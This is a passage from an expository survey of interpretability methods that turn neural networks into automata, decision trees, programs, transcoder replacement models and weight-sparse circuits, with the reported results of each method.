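The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from each network trained on one of seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states. It also recovered exactly the intended automaton from 36 of 54 networks trained on larger random languages. On such networks, an older method that divides the network's states into a fixed grid in advance often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds.

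### What the counterexamples exposed

Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to recognise sequences with balanced brackets. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting, since it would need a new state for every extra level. Each counterexample added one more level to the extracted automaton, which reached a depth of eight for one network. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced sequence that this network accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automaton for the same network reached a depth of only two.

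Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, was 100% accurate on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The method found within seconds that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds.

The extraction failed on the email network. The last automaton it produced had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training data. Extraction tends to produce large automata and run out of time when a network has learned an irregular rule. Even so, the failed attempt revealed errors in the email network, which had a perfect test score.

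### Imitating a controller whose mistakes add up

A controller's small disagreements with its teacher can build up, as they can for a model that steers a car. Suppose a tree copies a network that plays a video game and chooses a different move in 1% of the situations from the network's own games. In a game of 200 moves, the chance that the tree matches the network on every move is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. After its first different move, the tree may meet situations that its training data doesn't cover.

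An existing algorithm called DAgger addresses this by collecting data on the situations the student itself reaches. The student plays, the teacher labels each situation with the move it would have made, and the analysts add these examples to the data and retrain the student. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the student's mistakes lead to.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) found in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that DAgger produced much larger trees than necessary, because it treats every disagreement as equally bad. Their algorithm, VIPER, also uses the teacher's estimates of how much reward will follow from each move. It weights a situation s by

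weight(s) = expected reward after the best move − expected reward after the worst move

Suppose the ball in a game of Pong is far from the paddle, and the teacher predicts 10 points after the best move and 9.9 after the worst. The weight is the difference, 0.1. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, the predictions might be 10 and 8, which gives a weight of 2. VIPER draws training examples in proportion to these weights, so the second situation appears 20 times as often as the first, and more of the tree's branches cover situations where a wrong move loses many points.

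Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which a student's agreement with its teacher is a badly misleading measure of how well the student performs. The teacher moves left along a corridor and turns off one square before the end to collect a large reward. One student always moves left, so it disagrees with the teacher on only one square, but it misses the turn and gets nothing. Another student always moves right and disagrees almost everywhere, but it reaches a reward at the other end that is nearly as large. So for a controller, fidelity measured as the share of states where student and teacher agree can be far higher for a useless student than for a good one.

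On Atari Pong, VIPER's tree matched the network's perfect score with 769 nodes, while DAgger's tree needed 7,967. The network worked from screen images, but both trees received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. On a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 to the network's 4,189 and had 9,757 nodes.

### What can be proved about the tree

VIPER was designed to produce controllers that people could verify. Each path through a decision tree ends in a fixed action, so in a game with simple physics, the motion along each path follows linear equations. Existing software can search all these cases for one that breaks a requirement.

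Bastani and colleagues tried this on a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off three walls and the player must keep it from passing the paddle. VIPER's tree had 31 nodes and played every test game perfectly, but the software found a failure. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Either adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and the software then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses from any permitted starting position.

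They verified less about a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, because the proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. They also measured how far the inputs in Atari Pong could change without changing the chosen move. This took under three seconds per situation for VIPER's tree. For a neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four situations and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

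These proofs apply only to the tree. The original network did not make the mistake that the software found in the simplified Pong tree, though it may make others that nobody has found. The bank could use a verified tree in place of its network, but could not cite the proof as evidence that the network is safe.

A decision tree may be too large for people to follow even if software can verify it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER's trees. A person can still always list the tests that led to a particular move.

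### From recurrent networks to Python

Weiss and colleagues' automata can have many states with no obvious meaning. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) go further and turn the states into numbers that a short program can calculate with. Their method, MIPS, starts from examples of a task and has four steps.

First, MIPS searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs the task with 100% accuracy. Second, it simplifies the network's weights. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS converts the weights to a standard form with as many zeros as possible and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

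The third step turns the network's continuous states into discrete ones. On tasks with whole-number inputs, the states often form tight clusters at regular intervals. For example, if one internal value is always close to 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, these values equal 0.2 + 1.5k for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network appears to be storing the whole number k. MIPS does the same for several dimensions at once, and also looks for sets of clusters that could represent bits.

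After this step, a table lists the next state for every combination of state and input. The fourth step searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

When the task was adding two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which represent two bits. The program MIPS wrote uses one bit for the current digit of the answer and the other for the carry. At each position, it combines the two input digits with the old carry. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of these three values are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. This is the addition method children learn at school, but in base two. Michaud and colleagues used a program-checking tool called Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

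MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where a task counted as solved only if the program was 100% accurate. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but missed 13 of the tasks MIPS solved. Since the networks were also 100% accurate, each successful program agreed with its network on the test data. The networks were all small. The largest had 81 internal values, and 16 tasks needed only one.

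The method failed for two main reasons. Sometimes noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no exact formula fitted it. Other networks, including those that had to report the most frequent number so far, used continuous quantities, so there were no clusters to find.

### Programs from small transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, process all the earlier symbols at once. Their attention heads determine how much information each position takes from each earlier position. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations resemble those of a transformer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small trained transformers into a version of this language.

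They first rewrite the whole network as a program. The translation is exact if one normalising operation can be replaced by a linear one, but the program can be enormous. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines. They then remove lines and simplify the remaining ones as long as the outputs stay nearly the same. The three lines that were left calculate each character's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and output the character with the highest score. A one-layer network for the same task gave an equivalent program.

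Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if the program gives the same answer as the network at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. They trained networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested whether they still worked on strings of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, some networks worked on the longer strings and they could translate these networks, but translation failed on three other tasks where no network worked on the longer strings. For tasks based on formal languages, such as nested brackets, translation succeeded for 9 of the 14 networks that handled longer strings and none of the three that did not.

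They conclude that networks that generalise to longer inputs often contain a simple program, while the others rely on messier methods. They obtained the programs by removing parts of the network and checking the effect, which gives better evidence about its internal steps than matching outputs. But a failed translation does not prove that a network contains no simple program. For example, the method worked on networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 levels, and failed for 3 levels only because the linear replacement did not work.

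### Programs written by language models

MIPS and the RASP translation build programs from a fixed set of operations. Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to write the programs, which can then use any operation a programmer could.

*Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one stop at a time. The surrogate contains short programs that each score the possible next stops by a rule such as "go to the nearest". At each step, a small neural network called the router sets each program's weight, and the surrogate chooses the next stop using the weighted average of their scores.

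Training alternates between adjusting the router and rewriting the programs. To decide what to fix, Duan and colleagues look for steps where a program had a large weight, ranked a different stop first than the teacher did, and gave probabilities far from the teacher's. A language model revises the code based on the worst of these failures. It also writes new programs for steps where every existing one fails, and the procedure removes redundant programs.

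The surrogates chose similar stops to their teachers and produced routes of similar length. Those trained from one of the two teachers outperformed it on problems larger than those it had trained on, much as the dark matter formula did better on denser halos. People can read every rule and see its weight at each step, but the router that sets the weights is itself a neural network.

The largest networks in this line of work are language models, although so far the programs cover only some of their parts. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs that predict where attention heads look. The models included GPT-2, which has 144 heads, and Llama-3B, with about three billion weights and 672 heads. They score a program by its overlap with the real attention:

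overlap = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

If a head divides its attention among three words as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all its attention on the first word, the overlap is 0.7 / 1.3 = 54%. With the best available program for each head, the average overlap was 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for Llama-3B. The best program was usually one that Claude had written for a different head.

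Hayes and colleagues then put the programs into the running models in place of the heads' own attention. Replacing the best-matched 30 to 40% of heads had little effect on six question-answering tests. This isn't strong evidence that the programs are correct, because many of these heads contributed little in the first place. In GPT-2, deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them until roughly half were gone, and in the 1.1-billion-weight TinyLlama until about a third were. The programs had a clear advantage only beyond that point. They also determine only which words each head takes information from, while the network's own weights still determine what information it takes.

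Agents have written programs that matched a complete network's choices in every test, although the network was an unusual one. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave two agents the 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simple version of the video game Breakout. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were told to analyse the weights without running the network or the game. Each wrote a Python program within about six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested, and had the same average score over 1,000 games. Both agents found that the network tracks the ball's direction, predicts where it will land and moves the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

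However, GPT-6 Astra had written this network's weights directly, without training. Only about 4% of the weights were nonzero, and the important ones were so large that the units switched fully on or off. A network trained to play the same game had almost no zero weights, and most were small. Language models had also written the other networks that Goworek and colleagues had agents turn into code.

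In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra had to describe networks trained on three new games, using only their weights and no tools. It worked out where objects appeared on the board but missed most of the rules. It correctly named a version of Whac-A-Mole in all three runs, but thought the player hit a mole by stepping on it. The player actually had to stand still, which GPT-6 Astra interpreted as an action the player avoids. An auditor who relied on this description would mispredict the network's most important move. GPT-6 Astra might do better with Python and permission to run the network.

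## Replacing the inner computations of a language model

A language model reads text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It is hard to approximate such a model with a surrogate fitted only to its inputs and outputs. The bank's tree can choose its tests from some forty facts about an applicant, but a text has no such short list. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses small models with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens that read up to 256 tokens at a time, and even this allows about 10⁸⁴⁸ different texts. For each text, a surrogate would have to output 2,048 probabilities instead of one decision. To do this well, it would need to contain much of the model's knowledge of grammar and facts, and would probably be too large to read.

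Researchers therefore approximate the model's parts. Each part turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers can record both lists while the model runs, so they can train an interpretable model to imitate any part. A text of a million tokens provides a million training examples for every layer.

Hayes and colleagues' programs imitate attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The other main part of each transformer layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Attention and MLPs both read from the residual stream, a list of numbers kept for each position, and add their results to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes this stream as a shared memory. An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the stream, called its activation, multiplies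 its own fixed list of numbers by that activation, and adds the result to the stream.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons in an MLP respond to several unrelated things, which makes the MLP harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one concept. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 4B a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red". They found no neuron for red in the layer they examined. Instead, three neurons were active, each with several meanings.

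A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row, adds the results, and treats a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the layer detects only A. If A and B are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the totals for A and B are only 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works well when few concepts occur together, as is usual for a single token, but neither neuron represents a single concept.

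### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

To separate the concepts again, researchers train a wider layer with many more units than the original has dimensions, and allow only a few of the units to be active at once. They call these units features, a different use of the word from the facts about a loan applicant. There are two main designs. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a list of numbers from itself, and a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, set out the two losses side by side. With x for an MLP's input and y for its output, they are

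sparse autoencoder loss = average of ‖y − D · TopK(E · y)‖²

transcoder loss = average of ‖y − D · TopK(E · x)‖²

The table of weights E gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero, and D turns the remaining scores back into a list of numbers. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences.

The losses differ only in whether E multiplies y or x. A sparse autoencoder receives the layer's output and is trained to reconstruct it from a few features. It might learn a feature that is active whenever the output contains something about basketball, but this wouldn't show what in the layer's input led to it. A transcoder is trained to produce the output from the input, so it might learn a feature that detects "Michael Jordan" in the input and writes "basketball" to the output. This makes the transcoder a surrogate for the layer, and researchers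 can run the model with it in the layer's place. They can't do this with a sparse autoencoder, because it needs the layer's output.

### Anthropic's replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all of a language model's MLPs at once. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up what all the features in layers 1 to ℓ write there:

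ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a₁ + D_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here a₁ is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and D_(1→ℓ) holds the weights with which those features write to layer ℓ. Training minimises two losses added together:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖², summed over layers

sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c × size of the feature's output weights × its activation), summed over features

Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second loss works roughly like a count of active features, and c sets how quickly the penalty levels off. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

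Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then offering to the public. The largest ones compare as follows:

| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

A replacement model is a copy of a network with interpretable approximations in place of some components. Here the transcoder's predictions replace every MLP output, while attention works as before. For the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be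 higher.

Each layer of the replacement receives inputs that earlier errors have changed, so errors build up across layers, much as a controller's mistakes build up over time.

### Matching the original on one prompt

A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is not much use as an explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues make a corrected version, called a local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt and record how much each position attends to each earlier one, the numbers the model divides by to keep its activations at a steady scale, and the transcoder's error, y − ŷ, at every layer and position. They then hold all three fixed and add the error back to the transcoder's prediction. The result exactly matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt.

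This match is not evidence that the transcoder is right, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y for any ŷ. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match the original, because the error terms would supply the whole output. The error terms also apply only to the prompt they were computed from, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to an approximation that touches a curve at one point, like a tangent.

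Holding the attention and the divisors fixed makes the links between features linear, so the total input to a feature is a sum of contributions, each equal to an earlier feature's activation times a weight. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which leads from the prompt's tokens through features to the output. A graph can have millions of links, so they delete the parts with the least influence. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes, and 0.58 with 27.

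Completeness measures the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than from unexplained error terms. The replacement score is stricter, measuring the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. On one example prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

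Other groups have since built their own tools for the method, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list several that work with openly available models. A later tool, *CLT-Forge* (2026), reports a completeness of 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are for graphs that include the error terms, so they don't measure how often the uncorrected replacement would choose the same next token. The tool's transcoders explained 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Training a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for the Llama model took 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

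### What a graph can reveal, and what it misses

The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Some features respond to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Others respond to the rough sizes of the two numbers and promote answers near 92, and the two paths together lead to 95.

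Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the original model, setting internal values by hand to see how the output changed. When they reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the features for "ends in 5" weakened, while those for the approximate size were mostly unaffected. The model then confidently answered 98. Adding 9 to itself would explain the last digit, but a similar explanation fails when the features for the final 9 are reversed. The model then answered 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2. The graph therefore predicted which path an intervention would disrupt, but not the exact answer.

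The researchers also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

Because the method copies attention from the original model, it can't explain why the model attended to a particular word. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". The researchers also could not trace why the model refused a malware request written with scrambled capitals and spelling, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words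 were error terms.

Letting features write to later layers causes another problem. Suppose an MLP in the original model detects "Copenhagen", and a later MLP reads that result and writes "Denmark". Single-layer transcoders need two active features to imitate this. A cross-layer transcoder can use one, which detects "Copenhagen" and writes "Denmark" straight into the later layer. This produces the same output with a lower sparsity loss, but skips the intermediate step. If someone erased "Copenhagen" from the residual stream between the two layers, the original model would no longer write "Denmark", but the transcoder still would.

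In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Lange and colleagues demonstrate this problem in a small logical network whose true steps they knew. The transcoder turned chains of several steps into sums of single steps, and common sparsity penalties favoured this. They also report preliminary evidence from real language models, in which cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes gave very different accounts of the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed that, on a prompt about capital cities, the single-layer version had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter account is easier to read but may describe the model less accurately.

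### Whether transcoders improve on neurons

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders made better replacements than the model's own neurons with the weaker activations set to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. They then took each layer's output, computed from only its most active neurons, and passed it through a single weight matrix trained to correct it. These replacements gave next-token probabilities closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. This held for models from several families.

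The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained directly to match the original model's probabilities, while transcoders ordinarily are not. Even so, it shows that more accurate reconstruction does not always make a better replacement. Some of what a transcoder reproduces has little effect on the model's output.

Many transcoder features also turned out to be copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both closely matched those of one neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 models of increasing size, the shares were:

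| Model | Neuron features among all features | Neuron features among active features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The remaining features were less reproducible. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of the 4B model, changing only the random starting weights within each pair. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. When each had a million features, only about 22,000 had a match. Most features in the larger transcoders therefore depended on chance, much as the lower branches of an extracted tree can.

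They then compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored equally well, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. So the transcoder could reproduce the layer's outputs reasonably well and still predict poorly how small input changes would affect them.

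Transcoders did have advantages over neurons. For 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature actually responded to the phrase, while neurons did so for almost none. In the "red" example, features that combined two to four neurons had a clearer meaning than the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents the concepts found only with a transcoder.

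### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues train a language model that is easier to untangle, rather than approximating a tangled one. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They keep all the weights at first and gradually keep fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

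They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. A search procedure tried to remove as many parts as possible, fixing each removed part at its average value, while keeping the task loss at or below 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance on its task.

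The quotation mark circuit has just 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, then averages these marks over all the text so far. A high average indicates a list inside another list. The researchers realized that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. When they tested the full model, not just the circuit, it did wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability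 made the same mistake. The researchers had therefore used the circuit to predict errors on new inputs, which is good evidence that it explains the model's behavior.

These were among the simplest circuits, and each took a researcher about a day of work. Their components often have other functions too. The four main components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

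### Bridges to an existing model

A sparse model trained from scratch is a different model from the one that people use. To connect them, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model together with a set of bridges to an existing dense one. There is a bridge before every attention block and every MLP. One half of it, the encoder, converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half, the decoder, converts them back. Training combines four losses:

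- The sparse model should predict text well.
- Each bridge should convert accurately in both directions.
- If the dense model runs up to some point and the sparse model takes over, the final probabilities should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold if the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model runs each one. Training uses only the combinations with a single switch, because covering all of them would take too much compute.

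With the bridges, the sparse model is a surrogate that has to match the dense model at every stage, whereas earlier surrogates had to match only the final output. The bridges also let researchers test an explanation by changing a value in the sparse model and converting it into a change to the dense model. Gao and colleagues did this with two sparse models, each bridged to the same four-layer dense model.

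In the first experiment, the researchers gave the models code with a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they moved the value that encodes the type of mark towards what it would be for a single quotation mark. When they converted this change and applied it to the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

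The other experiment used the phrases "while True", which must be followed by a colon in Python, and "return True", which must be followed by a new line. One value in the sparse model was strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon. The researchers gave the models code ending in "return True" and moved this value towards its level for "while True". The dense model became more likely to output a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment. The researchers say this is consistent with having edited only part of the dense model's record of how the line began.

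Both results suggest that the sparse model's values correspond to something the dense model uses. But the tasks were simple, and the researchers chose the two values by hand and call the work preliminary. Even when a change moves the output in the right direction, the dense model may reach its answer by different steps from the sparse model's.

### Cost and later results

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because of hardware. An H100 graphics processor can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its units for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in all its other units. When a table is almost entirely zeros, the dense units spend most of their operations multiplying by zero. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce the computing power needed, but that sparse models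 of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

They therefore don't expect to interpret the most capable models completely, or to train such models in sparse form. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even if the method worked, explanations of complicated behaviour might be enormous, and they accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that can't be described simply. They hope instead to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, or to train bridged models for a narrow but important behaviour such as deception.

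Later work partly supports the claim that sparse training makes models more readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a single weight has a purpose that a person could describe. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed only if it applied to no more than half the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

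By this test, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a reliable description, as did 9.6% in another sparse model. Only 1.5% did in a dense model of the same design as the second sparse model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed. The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

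Small circuits may also be misleading. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduces Gao and colleagues' main results but argues that their search procedure produces circuits that don't reflect how the model works. Drori warns more generally that searching for the smallest circuit that still performs a task can favour misleading explanations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their circuits fail a stricter test that replaces the removed parts with a range of values they actually take, instead of a fixed average.

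### A test against known neurons

Nobody knows the right features for an ordinary language model, so nobody can check whether a transcoder has found them. Korznikov and colleagues built a model whose features are known, a five-layer Sparse Transformer trained on short children's stories. Unlike Gao and colleagues, who restrict weights, they restrict activations. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, 32 times the width of the residual stream, and only the 8 most active can contribute at each position. The MLP's output is therefore exactly a sum of 8 known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

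The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. Making a dense model just as wide raised the score only to 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from limiting the number of active neurons. For 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the correct next word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it.

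Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the third layer, giving both the correct settings of 8,192 features with 8 active at a time. For each method, they matched every neuron's true output vector to the most similar learned vector and averaged the cosine similarities. Separately, they distilled the layer into a dense one to study how neurons acquire several meanings.

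| Method | Reconstruction error | Average similarity to the true vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | 3.8% | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |

The transcoder did better on both measures, even though it never receives the output it has to produce. Its advantage persisted when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active features or the way of choosing them. With 4 active features, the similarity was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the sparse autoencoder. They attribute the advantage to the transcoder having to imitate a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder can rebuild the outputs accurately from vectors that the layer never uses.

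An average similarity of 0.709 is still far from recovering the neurons. It corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, compared with 0 for a perfect match and 90 for unrelated vectors. Picking the best match from 8,192 learned vectors also produces some similarity by chance. If those vectors pointed in random directions, the best match for each true vector would have an average similarity of about 0.24. The transcoder closed about 62% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and the sparse autoencoder about 30%. Because these scores are averages, some neurons may have been recovered almost exactly and others missed. About 3.5% of the model's neurons are almost never active and therefore nearly impossible to learn, but they can account for only a small part of the shortfall.

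The transcoder fell short even though conditions were unusually favourable. It had the same form as the layer it was imitating, so it could have copied the layer perfectly, and it reproduced 99% of the variation in the layer's outputs. Someone using a transcoder on an ordinary language model has to guess how many features there are and how many are active at once, and has no true vectors to compare with the learned ones.

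## Training an opaque model from an interpretable one's predictions

Every method so far starts with an opaque model. The bank can instead start with its old tree and train a new network, penalising the network during training whenever its outputs differ from the tree's. The aim is to gain accuracy while keeping the tree's reasons.

### Pre-hoc and co-hoc training

Acun and Nasraoui, in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*, describe two versions of this idea. In pre-hoc training, the analysts fit the interpretable model, freeze it, and then train the opaque model with

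loss = misfit of f to the true labels + λ × JS(f, g) + a penalty on large weights

where f is the opaque model's probability for a case, g is the interpretable model's, and λ sets how strongly g guides f. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each probability with the midpoint m = (f + g) / 2:

JS(f, g) = ½ KL(f, m) + ½ KL(g, m)

KL(p, m) = p ln(p / m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − m))

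If the network gives an applicant a 0.9 probability of repaying and the tree gives 0.6, the divergence is 0.063. If the tree gives 0.1 instead, it is 0.37. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so a few extreme disagreements can't dominate training. However, Acun and Nasraoui omit the midpoint when they write the loss out in full. That version has no upper limit, and it is unclear which one their experiments used.

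In co-hoc training, both models learn together. The loss gains a term for the interpretable model's error on the true labels, and each model moves towards the other. Acun and Nasraoui (2025), in *Pre-hoc and Co-hoc Explainability*, report that this can make the interpretable model up to 3% more accurate. Wang and Lin had suggested something similar for their hybrids of simple rules and a black box. They expected it to balance accuracy and transparency better but to need much more computation.

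Co-hoc training suits the bank less well because the bank would end up with different reasons from the ones its loan officers know. Co-hoc training also needs an interpretable model that can be adjusted in small steps, which rules out an ordinary tree. Pre-hoc training uses only the tree's outputs, so it works with any fixed model.

### Results on film ratings and home loans

Acun and Nasraoui used sparse logistic regression, a linear model with few non-zero coefficients, as the interpretable model. Their opaque model was a factorization machine, which adds a term for every pair of features to a linear score. It is much less opaque than a deep network, and setting all its pair terms to zero would let it match the logistic regression perfectly.

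They tested both methods on two MovieLens sets of film ratings, where the task is to predict whether a person will like a film, and on HELOC, a set of 10,459 applications for credit secured on a home. They report accuracy as AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Model | MovieLens 100k: AUC | Fidelity | MovieLens 1M: AUC | Fidelity | HELOC: AUC | Fidelity |
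| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable | 0.7655 | – | 0.7882 | – | 0.7616 | – |
| Plain opaque | 0.7784 | 0.8287 | 0.8078 | 0.8875 | 0.7703 | 0.7728 |
| Pre-hoc | 0.7801 | 0.9094 | 0.8033 | 0.9404 | 0.7698 | 0.8454 |
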